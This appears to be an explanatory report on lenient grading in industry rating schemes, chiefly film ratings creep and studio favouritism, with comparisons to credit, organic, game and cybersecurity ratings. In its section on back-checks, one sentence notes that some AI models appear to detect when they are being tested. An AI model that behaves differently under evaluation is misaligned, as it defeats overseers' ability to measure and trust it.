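# When industry rating schemes have resisted pressure to grade leniently

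## Industry rating schemes and the pressures on them

A rating scheme gives products, firms or securities a public grade, label or certificate. Governments run some of these schemes, but many industries grade their own products, either through a body they have set up or through graders they pay. Film, credit, organic food, video games and cybersecurity all have such schemes. Parents, investors and shoppers rely on the grades because they cannot easily inspect the product themselves. The firms being graded, however, have an interest in getting better grades, which usually bring in more money.

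In the American film rating system, for example, a PG-13 warns parents that some material may be inappropriate for children under 13 but lets a child of any age buy a ticket, while an R keeps out children under 17 unless a parent or adult guardian comes with them. A small difference in content can decide which of the two a film gets. The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) allow a PG-13 film to use one of the stronger sexual swear words once, as an expletive. A second use means an R unless two-thirds of the raters vote to make an exception.

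In 2011 Universal Pictures dropped *At the Mountains of Madness*, a $150 million horror film that the director Guillermo del Toro had been working on since the early 1990s. Del Toro blamed the R rating that he and the studio expected. "The 'R' did us in," he told the New Yorker, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Guillermo del Toro blames R rating for 'Madness' project biting the dust* (2011). The same article lists other worries at Universal, including a budget that could have grown well past $150 million and a snowbound period setting that would be hard to sell to a broad audience. A later Los Angeles Times article, *PG-13*, puts more weight on the rating. It reports that del Toro could not promise a PG-13 and that Universal doubted an R-rated film would earn back its investment. The expected rating counted against the film before there was any film to rate.

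PG-13 films made up 35.1% of the films rated in 2011 and took 54.4% of the US box office. *Why do Movie Studios Produce R-rated Films?* (Goff, Wilson and Zimmer, 2015) attributes the lower takings of R-rated films to the films themselves, not to the label. Studios' beliefs matter more to raters than the label's true effect, because a studio that thinks an R rating reduces takings will push for a PG-13 even if it is wrong. By May 2012 the association had heard nine appeals over that year's films, and in six of them the filmmakers wanted an R changed to a PG-13.

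### Three arrangements that share a name

People use "self-rating" loosely to describe a firm that grades itself, an industry body that grades its members, or an outside grader that the graded firm pays. How independent the grader is from the firm differs among these arrangements, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

A recent dispute over Instagram involved this difference. In October 2025 Meta announced that Instagram would limit what users under 18 could see, with filters inspired by the PG-13 film rating. Meta designed the filters, ran them and chose the label, so it was describing its own product in terms that looked like someone else's grade. The Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the large film studios, owns PG-13 as a registered mark, and under its rules nobody may apply the symbol to their own product. Reuters' *Meta to limit PG-13 rating use for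 teen accounts* (2026) reports that the association sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter. The two settled in March 2026, and Meta agreed to limit its references to PG-13. In the Motion Picture Association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), the association's chairman said the deal would help keep parents from conflating the two systems. Meta's original announcement, *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), now carries a note that the association is "not rating any content on Instagram" and does not endorse the settings.

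In film and video games, an industry body employs the graders. The industry as a whole founded that body, but a studio or publisher does not pick the individuals who grade its product. Credit rating, organic food and much of cybersecurity use outside graders, which are separate organisations with many clients. The firm being graded pays the grader and can usually choose among several.

Some cases fall between these types. A developer that releases a game only online fills in a questionnaire, and its answers automatically determine the rating. This is close to self-grading, though the ratings board can test the game after release and correct the rating.

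Organic food and much of credit rating also differ from the rest because their private graders work under public law. The US Department of Agriculture writes the organic rules and approves, or accredits, the certifiers. In credit, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) registers rating agencies and must examine them every year. It publishes the essential findings in an annual report, most recently in April 2026 (SEC, *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*). The report must also cover how the agencies responded to any serious deficiencies (SEC, 2025).

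The SEC also decides which kinds of securities an agency may rate as a registered agency. Egan-Jones, a small agency, lost its registration for government debt and asset-backed securities more than a decade ago and applied to get it back. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the SEC questioned whether the firm had the money and management to produce ratings "with integrity". The SEC declined the application in August, and Egan-Jones (2026) responded that it expected to be able to address any concerns. No public authority has comparable power over who may rate films in the United States. So if credit or organic grades turn out to be honest, government oversight may be part of the reason.

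### The five schemes

The Motion Picture Association and the National Association of Theatre Owners write the film rating rules together. A division of the Motion Picture Association, the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), grades the films through a board of parents. Raters must have a child between five and fifteen when they join and may have no other tie to the entertainment industry. CARA keeps the names of its ordinary raters secret to protect them from pressure by producers, distributors and the public. Producers and distributors pay for the ratings, with fees based on the film's cost and the company's size. The ratings are intended for parents, 84% of whom consider them accurate, according to *91% of American Parents Find Film Ratings Help Make Better Movie Choices* (2023), a survey the Motion Picture Association published about its own scheme. The association's members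 must submit every film they release in American theatres, while other companies may release theirs without a rating. An R rating reduces a film's teenage audience. The harshest rating, NC-17, excludes everyone aged 17 and under, and theatres are reluctant to give such films their best screening times.

A filmmaker who dislikes a rating can cut the film and resubmit it, or appeal. Studios and theatre companies hold most of the seats on the appeals board, but members may not hear a case in which their own company has an interest. Overturning a rating takes a two-thirds majority, and each member who votes to overturn it must believe that the original rating was "clearly erroneous". Neither side may mention the rating's effect on the film's earnings, though that is often the reason for the appeal. Wes Anderson and an executive from Focus Features won a PG-13 for *Asteroid City* on appeal (CARA,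 2023), but a year later Kevin Smith failed to overturn the R rating for *The 4:30 Movie* (CARA, 2024).

The video game industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, and the board both writes the rating standard and applies it. For a boxed game, the publisher completes a questionnaire and supplies a video that must include the most extreme content. At least three trained raters then watch the video, according to the ESRB's *Ratings Process*. They do not play the whole game first, partly because many games take 50 hours or more. Like the film raters, they are anonymous and must have no ties to the industry. The publisher pays a fee that depends on the game's budget and can exceed $10,000, according to Game Developer. Parents are again the main audience. Vance (2006), in *Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance*, told Congress that 83% of parents whose children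 played games knew the ratings and 74% used them regularly.

A Mature rating, meant for ages 17 and up, restricts where a publisher can advertise and leads many shops to check buyers' ages. Having no rating can be worse. The scheme is voluntary, but every console maker and some retailers require a rating, according to the ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A publisher that hides content from the raters can be fined up to $1 million.

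A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Each agency writes its own scale and methods, and its own analysts assign the grades. US law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so public oversight mostly covers conduct, conflicts of interest and resources. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) describes how Fitch became a substantial third competitor in a market long dominated by Moody's and S&P. Investors once paid for ratings, but since the 1970s the large agencies have mostly charged the borrower that issues the debt, a model called issuer-pays. SEC rule 17g-5 is meant to address the conflicts this creates, though an SEC official has hinted at a review of whether the rule works, according to GlobalCapital's *SEC ratings watchdog floats reassessing rule 17g-5*. Investors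 rely on the grades, and many funds are allowed to hold only debt above a certain grade. A borrower with a lower grade pays more interest, and can lose whole groups of buyers if its grade falls below the minimum those funds require.

Organic certification is simpler in one respect, because a farm either has the certificate or does not. Congress created the national programme, and USDA (2021) counted 77 accredited certifiers working in the United States and abroad. Most are private organisations, but state agriculture departments in Iowa, Colorado and Utah also certify. The farm or food business chooses a certifier and pays it. Shoppers depend almost completely on the seal, since an organic carrot looks like any other. They spent $55.1 billion on organic products in the United States in 2019. A business that loses its certificate can no longer sell its goods as organic, so it also loses the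 higher price. In 2020 certifiers and the department suspended or revoked the certificates of 676 operations, when about 45,600 businesses held one.

Cybersecurity has several schemes. For payment cards, a council founded by the card networks writes the security standard, and large merchants hire approved assessors to check their systems. Banks and card networks rely on the results, and a merchant that fails can face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. On the web, companies called certificate authorities issue certificates vouching that a site controls its address. Browser makers and the authorities agree on common rules, and each authority pays an auditor to confirm that it follows them. Nearly everyone who uses a browser depends on these certificates, mostly without knowing it. If a browser maker stops trusting an authority, that authority's certificates become nearly worthless.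 Companies also pay to display badges called privacy seals on their websites, and the ESRB has run a privacy seal programme alongside its game ratings.

### Where the pressure comes from, and what pushes back

Lenient grading means giving a better grade than the scheme's stated standard warrants. A firm that wants it rarely needs to offer a bribe. It has more ordinary means:

- Fees: a grader that lives on payments from the firms it grades loses income when it loses a client.
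- Choice of grader: a firm can hire whichever grader it expects to be mildest, or ask several and use only the best result, a practice known as ratings shopping.
- Membership and friendship: people who run a scheme together may go easy on one another, and so may an inspector who has known a client for years.
- Threats to leave: a voluntary scheme loses authority, as well as money, if a large firm walks out.
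- Control of access to information: the firm often decides what the grader gets to see, as when a game publisher prepares the video that the raters watch.

Several pressures discourage lenient grading. A grader needs a reputation for accuracy, because a grade that nobody believes is worth nothing to the firms that buy it. Rivals also complain. For example, a farmer who bears the full cost of organic methods has good reason to report a neighbour who does not. Gatekeepers such as retailers, console makers and browser makers can shut a product or a grader out of the market. People who lose money by relying on a careless grade may sue. The threat of legislation underlies all these pressures, because legislators can replace a private scheme that they no longer trust.

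A scheme's overall record is weak evidence of how well it resists this pressure, because firms have little reason to contest most grades. Of the 1,133 ratings that the ESRB gave in 2005, half were E, for Everyone, and only 12% were Mature. An accurate grade for a puzzle game is little guide to how the board would treat the publisher of a violent bestseller with a lot of money at stake. The useful evidence comes from cases where a firm had a strong reason to want a better grade and some means of pressing for it. AI developers are now in that position when they grade their own models, and the AI standards bodies proposed in 2026 would have to grade firms in the same position. The five industries differ in who sets the standard, who pays, who chooses the grader, who checks the work and who can punish. The question is which of those features went with honest grades when the pressure was real.

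## What lenient grading is and how it is measured

A grade is lenient if it is better than the stated standard warrants, given the evidence the grader had or was required by its own procedures to collect. Suppose a farmer gets an organic certificate by showing an inspector forged purchase records. The certificate is a mistake if the inspector did everything the rules require and was still fooled, but it is lenient if the inspector skipped a required check that would have exposed the forgery. The inspector's motive does not matter, so waiving a rule out of friendship is as lenient as waiving it for money.

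Leniency is measured against the scheme's own standard, so a scheme with a low standard can still grade honestly. Its certificates may be of little use, but that is the fault of whoever wrote the standard.

### What can be mistaken for leniency

Honest grading mistakes should favour the client about as often as they hurt it, and they should not become more common when the client has more to lose. Herpfer and Maturana built a test on this idea in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, using loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating, so that a downgrade can directly cost the borrower money. Under Disney's $2.25 billion credit line from 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A cost nothing, while a further downgrade to A- could add about $225,000 a year in interest. An agency that looked only at Disney's finances would have no reason to treat the two downgrades differently.

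Across the loans in the study, agencies downgraded less often when the downgrade would cost the client more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade each quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, or about one-fourth of the average rate. The pattern also held after a crash in commodity prices, when the affected firms had little chance of hiding their troubles, so it is hard to attribute the result to borrowers concealing bad news.

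Honest mistakes can push published grades upwards through ratings shopping. If three agencies each err at random and the borrower publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be too high on average, even though no agency graded leniently. Herpfer and Maturana reduced this problem by following the same agency's ratings of the same borrower over time.

Grades can also rise because the products have improved. According to S&P Global's *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), the agency upgraded 9.6% of the companies it rated in 2024 and downgraded 5.8%. Those figures alone are not evidence of leniency, since the companies may have become safer. The default rate within each grade should stay about the same if the companies became safer, but rise if the agency relaxed its standards.

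Sometimes a scheme changes its standard openly. The British film board, the BBFC, consults the public every four to five years and revises its guidelines. It spoke to 12,000 people for the latest version, which took effect in May 2024, according to *Our new Classification Guidelines. Shaped by you*. A film that gets a milder rating under new guidelines than it would have under the old ones has not been graded leniently, because parents can find out what changed. But the industry can press for a weaker standard as well as for milder individual grades, and a scheme deserves little credit for grading strictly against a standard that the industry has weakened.

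Finally, the applicants may be worse than average because of adverse selection, in which a certificate attracts the firms that most need to look respectable. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that 5.4% of websites with a seal from the company TRUSTe were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. However, the seal's rules did not restrict spam or intrusive advertising software, so some of the untrustworthy sites may have met them.

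### Four yardsticks

The most direct way to check a grade is to compare it with what happens later. Credit rating has the best data for this, because S&P has default rates for every grade and year since 1981. The agency uses them mainly to test how well its grades rank borrowers, with a measure called the Gini ratio. In *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, Tasche (2006) explains the ratio by imagining two borrowers picked at random, one that defaulted and one that did not. The ratio is the probability that the survivor had the better grade, minus the probability that the defaulter had it. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and S&P's ratings scored 89.4% in 2024.

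An agency can rank borrowers well and still grade them leniently. If it moved every borrower up one grade, the order would be almost unchanged, and so would the Gini ratio. Detecting leniency therefore requires comparing the default rate in each grade with the rate that the grade is supposed to imply. But S&P defines its main grades in words, without default rates. In S&P Global Ratings (2025), for example, a B borrower is more vulnerable than a BB borrower but can currently meet its commitments. Past default rates are the obvious substitute, but they vary widely from year to year. Among companies rated B, 0.25% defaulted in 2007 and 13.84% in 1991, compared with a long-run average of 2.93%.

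Rare failures make the comparison harder still. From 1981 to 2024, no company rated AAA at the start of a year defaulted during that year, so yearly defaults are almost useless for checking the top grade. Even where failures are more common, moderate leniency can escape notice. Tasche simulated a grade with a forecast default rate of 2% and tested the forecast on five years of data, using a strict statistical threshold. The test rejected the forecast 99% of the time when the true rate was 5%, but only about 20% of the time when it was 2.5%.

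When outcomes are not yet available, or never will be, a researcher can ask someone with no stake in the result to grade the same item. In *A validity test of movie, television, and video game ratings*, parents scored products with a separate evaluation tool. They agreed with the industry when it labelled something unsuitable for children, but disagreed with many of the labels that marked material as suitable for children of various ages. Lenient grading would produce this pattern, but the parents may also have been applying a different standard. Parents also disagree with one another. In Iowa State University's *Parents prefer media content ratings system in national study*, the psychologist Douglas Gentile argues that if parents cannot agree on the right age for a given kind of content, no age-based rating can be valid. His conclusion seems too strong, since a rating can still aim at the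 majority view, but the disagreement does mean that a few dissenting parents cannot prove a rating wrong.

An outside content measure relies on counts rather than opinion. *Industry Television Ratings for Violence, Sex, and Substance Use* (2016) recorded how many seconds of each risky behaviour appeared in 323 television episodes. Film researchers use similar counts to look for ratings creep. Counts are easy to repeat and do not shift with public taste, but they can miss context. Ten seconds of slapstick may score the same as ten seconds of torture.

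Credit researchers use a similar method with company accounts and market data. In *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?*, Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo estimated how agencies turned a firm's characteristics into a rating. A firm rated AAA in 1985 would have received AA- by 2009 with the same characteristics, which suggests that corporate ratings became stricter. Defaults within each grade also fell, so ratings seem to have tightened more than any increase in risk justified. However, the result depends on which characteristics the model includes. A model that compares each firm with the average firm of its time shows little tightening.

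The last method is the back-check, a second, independent measurement of something the grader has already measured, such as a second laboratory's test of another sample from the same field. This leaves less to argue about than a second opinion on the whole grade, but it is expensive, so a scheme can usually afford it for only a small share of items. The item may also have changed since the first visit. A firm that knows what the checkers will look at can prepare for them, and some AI models appear to detect when someone is testing them. A back-check also misses a grader who measures correctly but then awards too generous a grade.

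The five industries differ in which of these yardsticks they offer.

| Industry | Later outcomes | Disinterested verdict | Outside content measure | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | None that anyone can trace to a rating | Panels of parents | Counts of violence, sex and swearing | Comparing the released film with the rated version |
| Credit | Defaults | Agencies that investors pay | Models using accounts and market data | Few, since agencies do not audit borrowers |
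| Organic food | Fraud that comes to light | A second inspector's decision | Tests for pesticide residue | Repeat inspections and laboratory tests |
| Video games | None that anyone can trace to a rating | Panels of parents | Counts of content during play | Testing games after release |
| Cybersecurity | Breaches and wrongly issued certificates | A second assessor | Automated scans | Repeating the original security tests |

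Leniency is hardest to judge in film and video game ratings, because nobody can observe whether a particular film harmed a particular child. Claims of leniency have to rest on opinions and counts. Cybersecurity ratings can be compared with actual breaches, but companies may not notice or disclose a breach, and a skilled attacker can get into a well-protected system.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a grade is supposed to mean that about 1 product in 100 fails within a year, but 3 in 100 products with that grade fail. In an ordinary year, 3 in 100 ungraded products fail too.

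If ungraded products also failed at 3 in 100 this year, the year was ordinary and the grade was worthless to buyers, because graded products did no better than the rest. Leniency is then a serious possibility. If ungraded products failed at 9 in 100, something hurt the whole industry, and graded products were still only a third as likely to fail. In that case, the grader broke its promise if the grade meant 1 in 100 every year, but may have kept it if the grade meant 1 in 100 on average over good and bad years. Tasche notes that people usually read the large agencies' credit ratings roughly as averages of this kind.

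The number of graded products also matters. With 100 products, 3 failures are weak evidence of lenient grading, because a grade with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 would produce 3 or more failures about 8% of the time by luck. With 10,000 products, the same failure rate would mean 300 failures where the grader expected 100, and luck could not plausibly explain that if the products failed independently.

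But products often fail together, for example when a recession hits many borrowers at once. Tasche considers 1,000 borrowers with a forecast default rate of 1%, of whom 19 default. The chance of at least that many defaults is 0.7% if defaults are independent but 11.1% if they are mildly correlated. With the same mild correlation, the chance of 300 or more failures among the 10,000 invented products is about 1.4%. That is still suspicious, but it is much weaker evidence of lenient grading than the sample size suggests. Data from more years would help, but adding products from the same year would hardly do so, because the same bad year affects them all.

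Now suppose that the pool of applicants changed. Sound products never fail, weak ones fail one time in five, and the grader's inspection catches four out of five weak products. Last year 950 sound and 250 weak products applied. The inspection missed 50 of the weak ones, so 1,000 products got the grade, and 10 of them later failed. This year 850 sound and 750 weak products applied. The same inspection missed 150 weak ones, so 1,000 products again got the grade, but 30 later failed. The failure rate tripled although the grader was as careful as before. The grader was not lenient if the standard only requires a product to pass the inspection. But if the standard is a failure rate of 1 in 100, a grader that knows the pool has worsened and keeps the old inspection is becoming lenient.

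### When the public becomes more tolerant

The case is harder when the public comes to accept stronger content and the grader relaxes its standards to match. A film that would once have been rated R now gets a PG-13, and most parents are satisfied with that rating.

On one view, film ratings that loosen as parents' values change are not lenient. Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, the purpose of the ratings is "to reflect the current values of the majority of American parents". The Classification and Rating Administration tells its raters to choose the rating they think most parents would choose, and it surveys parents to keep up with their concerns. A rating is then a prediction of what today's parents would think, and a rater who applied the values of 1990 would be wrong.

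On the opposite view, a rating should describe what is in the film or protect children from it. The last major change to the system came in 1990, according to Deseret News (2025), so a parent who learned what PG-13 meant as a teenager may reasonably expect it to mean the same now. A film also doesn't become less frightening to a child because adults have got used to violence. Parents may also have become more tolerant partly by watching films that the raters had passed, in which case raters who follow those parents are partly following their own earlier decisions.

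Under the definition used here, the stated standard determines whether a grade is lenient. For most content the American rules support the more forgiving view, but they also set some fixed limits. A PG film may not include drug use, so a PG rating for a film that showed it would be lenient no matter how relaxed parents had become.

The forgiving view also depends on raters following parents' standards rather than loosening their own first. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that parents considered PG-13 films with intense gun violence more suitable for ages 15 and up, even when the violence seemed justified. This suggests that raters may be too lenient about guns even by parents' current standards, though a PG-13 is a warning about younger children and doesn't mean that a film suits every 13-year-old. In the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High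 Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026), 91% of parents said the ratings helped them make better choices. This general satisfaction is weaker evidence, because a parent can find ratings helpful and still think that a particular film got the wrong one.

### Accurate grades and obeyed grades

Sellers can enforce a rating whether or not it is accurate. If a cashier refuses to sell a Mature-rated game to a 14-year-old, that shows the cashier followed the label, but not that the game deserved it or that a milder game deserved its Teen rating. The Federal Trade Commission's undercover tests in 2012, in which 13% of under-age shoppers managed to buy Mature-rated games and 24% got tickets to R-rated films, therefore measured only how often sellers enforced the ratings.

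The people who enforce a grade are often not the people who decide it. Theatres, for example, check ages at the door but do not rate the films, so the raters can be careful while the theatres are careless, or the reverse. Following grades closely can even make a lenient grade more harmful. If ratings are inflated, a pension fund that follows a rule to buy only highly rated debt will lose more money than one that does its own research.

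## Film ratings and standards that loosen over time

The basic design of American film ratings has hardly changed since 1968, which makes them useful for studying slow changes in what a grade means. Researchers have found that films with the same rating became more violent over the decades, and that films from the large studios, whose trade association runs the scheme, got milder ratings than independent films with similar content. The studios' advantage is harder to justify than the rise in violence, which may only mean that raters followed parents' changing standards.

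### How a film gets its rating

The ratings replaced a stricter form of self-regulation. From 1934 the studios' association threatened a $25,000 fine for releasing a film without a certificate under the Hays Code, a set of moral rules that banned "lustful" kissing and jokes about toilets. By the 1950s popular films were breaking the code, while states and cities ran their own censorship boards. Jack Valenti, who took over the association in 1966, introduced the ratings two years later with the theatre owners as partners. The MPAA's *"G" Is for Golden* (2018), the association's own history of the scheme, describes them as partly a way to keep government censors out. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, legislators proposed compulsory ratings, and theatres promised to check young people's identification at R-rated films. The checks made the ratings harder to get around but did not change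 how the board awarded them.

Raters watch the finished film and vote before discussing it, so that they don't influence each other's first impressions. A senior rater then leads a discussion, and the group settles on a rating and records the content that led to it. Kelly McMahon, the board's chair, told NBC DFW that at least five raters must have seen the film and that a simple majority decides. The studios have no vote, but the head of their association appoints the chair, with the agreement of the theatre owners' president, and the chair selects the senior raters who deal with filmmakers.

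Filmmakers can cut a film and resubmit it at no extra charge. The chair may also comment on a script or on single scenes before the film is finished. Directors are sometimes under contract to deliver a certain rating, and they often make cuts to get it. A film edited this way is likely to end up just inside the limit, though this is not leniency.

Filmmakers rarely appeal their ratings. The board rated 29,791 films between 1968 and September 2018, and filmmakers appealed 428 of those ratings (1.4%). They won 165 times, which is 39% of appeals and 0.6% of all films. In 2017 they appealed five of 563 ratings and won once. A filmmaker who dislikes a rating can often cut the film instead of appealing, so the small number of appeals doesn't show that the board resists pressure.

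The appeals process can also correct ratings that are too harsh but not ones that are too lenient. Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, only the film's producer or distributor may appeal, and only for the next milder rating. Parents and rival studios cannot argue that a rating is too mild. Representatives of religious groups may watch the hearing but may not speak or vote. Still, 165 successful appeals in fifty years are too few to explain much of a general loosening.

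### The evidence for ratings creep

Ratings creep is the appearance of stronger content under the same rating over time. In *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films*, Thompson and Yokota (2004) searched for earlier tests of it and found none. They matched films released between 1992 and 2003 with content scores from two websites that describe films for parents. Kids-in-Mind gives each film separate scores for violence and gore, sex and nudity, and profanity. Screen It! covers 15 categories, but its data began only in mid-1996. The study covered 1,906 films, according to Esensten's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*.

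Thompson and Yokota then tested whether films with the same rating scored higher in later years. Violence rose in PG and PG-13 films, sexual content rose in PG, PG-13 and R films, and profanity rose in PG-13 and R films, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'*. They concluded that the board had become less strict and that some PG-13 films of the early 2000s might have received an R in 1992.

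A rise in the average violence of PG-13 films does not by itself show that the ratings board has become more lenient. Suppose the board gave an R to every film that scored above 15 on some scale of violence. If studios stopped making PG-13 films that scored 8 and made more that scored 14, the average PG-13 film would become more violent even though the board's limit had not changed. Studios have good reason to make films close to the limit, since violence sells and an R keeps teenagers out. To show lenient grading, a study has to find that the board now gives a PG-13 to films it would once have rated R.

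Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer (2010), in *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, come closer to showing that. They coded how explicit the violence and sex were in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006, starting 18 years before the ratings were introduced. The ratings board kept the most explicit sex in R-rated films throughout. But it increasingly gave a PG-13 to violent films that would once have received an R, and R-rated films also became more violent. Average violence in both categories would rise if moderately violent films moved from R to PG-13, because R would lose some of its mildest films and PG-13 would gain some of its most violent. The averages would also rise if all films became more violent, so the evidence that similar films changed category matters more.

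The two studies disagree about sexual content. Thompson and Yokota covered a shorter period and included many less popular films. They also measured sexual content generally, while Nalkur and colleagues looked at how explicit it was. Either difference could explain the disagreement. The evidence for ratings creep is therefore strongest for violence, where both studies found it.

Guns may account for part of the increase. Reviewed's *MPAA Study* describes research published in *Pediatrics* in 2013, which found that gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985. From 2009 onwards, PG-13 films contained at least as much violence as R-rated films, although many R-rated films are dramas and comedies that get the rating for sex or language. The 1985 baseline also matters, because PG-13 was only a year old then. The association had created it after parents objected to a scene in *Indiana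 Jones and the Temple of Doom*, a PG film, in which a priest tears out a man's beating heart. Some kinds of film then moved up from PG to PG-13, including the James Bond films, which would add gunfire to the new category without any loosening by the board.

In other respects the ratings have become stricter. The film critic SDG points out in *Ratings Creep?* that *Big* and *Eight Men Out* were rated PG in the 1980s despite using the strongest swear word, as was *The Goonies* despite a reference to drugs. None of the three would get a PG today. Franco Zeffirelli's *Romeo and Juliet* went from G to PG when it was re-released. The stricter treatment of swearing and drugs suggests that the board was not simply giving way to studios, though studios may not have minded much, since a PG-13 does not keep anyone out of the theatre.

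### Milder ratings for the association's members

Studies of ratings creep compare films from different years. In *The Ratings Game*, Waguespack and Sorenson (2011) asked whether the board treats companies differently when their films have similar content. They also took their content measure from Kids-in-Mind, and their sample contained 2,404 films, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG?*. For a given level of content, films distributed by the association's members got milder ratings than films from independent distributors. Films by well-connected producers and directors also got milder ratings. New films by directors with a history of R-rated films got harsher ratings than their content alone would predict.

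Sorenson gave the example of a film with a moderate Kids-in-Mind score of 12, which might be twice as likely to get an R if its distributor is independent rather than a major studio (University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood's Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies*, 2010). Yale Alumni Magazine reports a smaller gap for films on the border between PG-13 and R, with big studios' films 26% less likely to get an R. The gap may vary with the level of content.

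A milder rating could be worth a lot of money. PG and PG-13 films in the sample earned 76% more at the box office than R-rated films. But the two groups also differ in budget, subject and advertising, so changing an independent film's rating from R to PG-13 would not raise its earnings by 76%.

Waguespack and Sorenson offer three explanations:

- Power: the raters favour large studios and famous filmmakers because they feel pressure to do so.
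- Halo effect: a producer's good reputation makes the raters see the same material as more acceptable.
- Typecasting: the raters expect a filmmaker's next film to deserve the same rating as the previous ones.

Of power, halo effects and typecasting, only power is clearly a form of capture, where a scheme comes to serve the firms it grades instead of the people who rely on the grade. A rater influenced by a halo effect may be trying to serve parents and failing. The rating is still lenient, but protecting raters from pressure would not help if nobody is pressuring them. Typecasting can make a rating too harsh as easily as too mild, and it hurts a member studio that hires a director known for R-rated films.

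The study cannot show which explanation is right. Fear of losing customers is an unlikely cause, because it should have made the board more lenient with independents, which the rules allow to release films unrated. Independents also submitted 75% of the films rated in 2017, although members probably pay more per film. If the members' power is the cause, it more likely comes from their control of the association that appoints the board's chair.

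Another, innocent explanation is that large studios are better at editing their films to fit the board's rules. Some of those rules are more exact than a Kids-in-Mind score. Two films could have the same profanity score although one uses the strongest swear word once and the other uses it twice, and normally only the second would get an R. A studio that submits films every month knows where to cut, while an independent distributor with an adult audience may accept the R and save the cost of editing. In that case the board would have applied its standard correctly to both films.

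Access to advice might also matter. Matt Stone, co-creator of *South Park*, said that the board refused to explain the NC-17 it gave his early independent film *Orgazmo*, so he could not tell what to cut. The Capital Research Center retells this account from *This Film Is Not Yet Rated*, a 2006 documentary by Kirby Dick that attacked the board. Stone had an interest in the dispute, and the association has since made its senior raters' names public and created a position for dealing with filmmakers. But if members did get better advice, they would have an unfair advantage even if every final rating was accurate.

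Yale Alumni Magazine illustrates the bias by comparing *Lost in Translation*, which got an R, with *Must Love Dogs*, a Warner Brothers comedy that Sorenson considers equally risqué but that got a PG-13. The example is weaker than it looks because Focus Features, which released *Lost in Translation*, belonged to Universal, a member of the association. The statistical result is based on the whole sample and doesn't depend on this pair.

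### How well the replies answer the findings

Valenti called Thompson and Yokota's study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society had not changed. He told Esensten that standards of acceptability had changed in 15 years, and that television had changed with them. Joan Graves, who later chaired the board, similarly argues in the MPAA's history that the scheme has lasted partly because it reflects parents' standards instead of setting them.

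The board's rules support this defence, but the defence also requires evidence that parents' views of violence changed. Valenti gave only general examples, such as the 1969 success of the X-rated film *Midnight Cowboy*. The association has run annual surveys since the late 1960s, but the figures it has published from them show only whether parents know the ratings and find them useful.

In the association's 2018 survey of 1,559 parents, only 21% thought that PG-13 films contained too much action or fantasy violence, compared with 37% for graphic violence and 47% for the strongest swear word. That fits the board's claim that parents mind bloodless violence less than sex or swearing, though the Annenberg research on guns described earlier is evidence against it. A survey from a single year cannot show that parents used to be stricter.

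Parents' answers to the survey also depended heavily on the question. When asked directly, 68% said that the strongest swear word should not appear in PG-13 films. But when asked to rate imaginary films, parents on average began to give an R only at about three uses of the word. And 47% said that PG-13 films had too many graphic sex scenes, although PG-13 films never contain them. The association suggests that these parents meant that any such scene would be too many. If parents' views are this hard to determine, the board can choose among several defensible standards, and it will be difficult to prove that it chose one to suit the studios.

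The raters may also have become used to violence faster than other parents. *Rating the Ratings* (Brand, 2014) describes a study in which parents watched a series of film scenes and became less likely to call for an R as they saw more sex and violence. The board's raters watch around three films a day and may serve for seven years. The board's rules address a narrow version of this problem by letting the chair space out screenings of different cuts of the same film, so that raters do not lose their sensitivity to it. If repeated exposure did make ratings more lenient, the cause would not be industry capture.

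None of this explains the members' advantage. Studios and independents release films to the same public in the same year, so changes in public taste or in raters' tolerance for violence should help both equally. Graves also argues that parents who feel misled by a rating are less likely to come back, which hurts the whole industry. That gives the board a reason to avoid obvious mistakes, but parents are unlikely to notice that one company's borderline films get a PG-13 slightly more often than another's.

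Doubts about the content data apply to both findings, though in different ways. SDG asks whether the websites described films as fully in their early years as they did later. Screen It! acknowledged that it had become more careful about recording religious profanity. If reviewers became more thorough, later films would score higher even if their content had not changed, which would look like ratings creep. Thompson and Yokota found that the two websites' scores agreed well, but both websites could have become more thorough over the same period. The study by Nalkur and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers coded the films themselves.

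A gradual change in thoroughness would distort the comparison between members and independents less, as long as both released films throughout the period. SDG's other complaint, that the scores ignore context, is a bigger problem for that comparison. If big studios make more fantasy and independents make more realistic drama, the board could have good reason to rate two films with the same score differently. The members' advantage is a real statistical pattern that changing norms cannot explain, but it does not prove favouritism.

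Future studies may have better material, because in November 2025 the association published a guide explaining the common descriptions attached to its ratings, such as "bloody images" or "strong violence". A former senior rater quoted by Deseret News called it the most information the board had ever given out. Researchers will be able to compare later films with those definitions, which will make it harder for the board to loosen its standard unnoticed.

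### What the PG-13 trademark protects

The Motion Picture Association can act quickly when an outsider uses its PG-13 label, because the label is a certification mark, reserved for products the mark's owner has approved. In the Instagram dispute described earlier, the association objected on the day of Meta's announcement in October 2025 and sent a cease-and-desist letter two weeks later. By late December, three months before the settlement, Meta had already changed its wording from "guided by" PG-13 to "inspired by" ratings for ages 13 and up. The association's complaint was about confusion between the two systems, so the association did not need to show that Meta's filters were bad.

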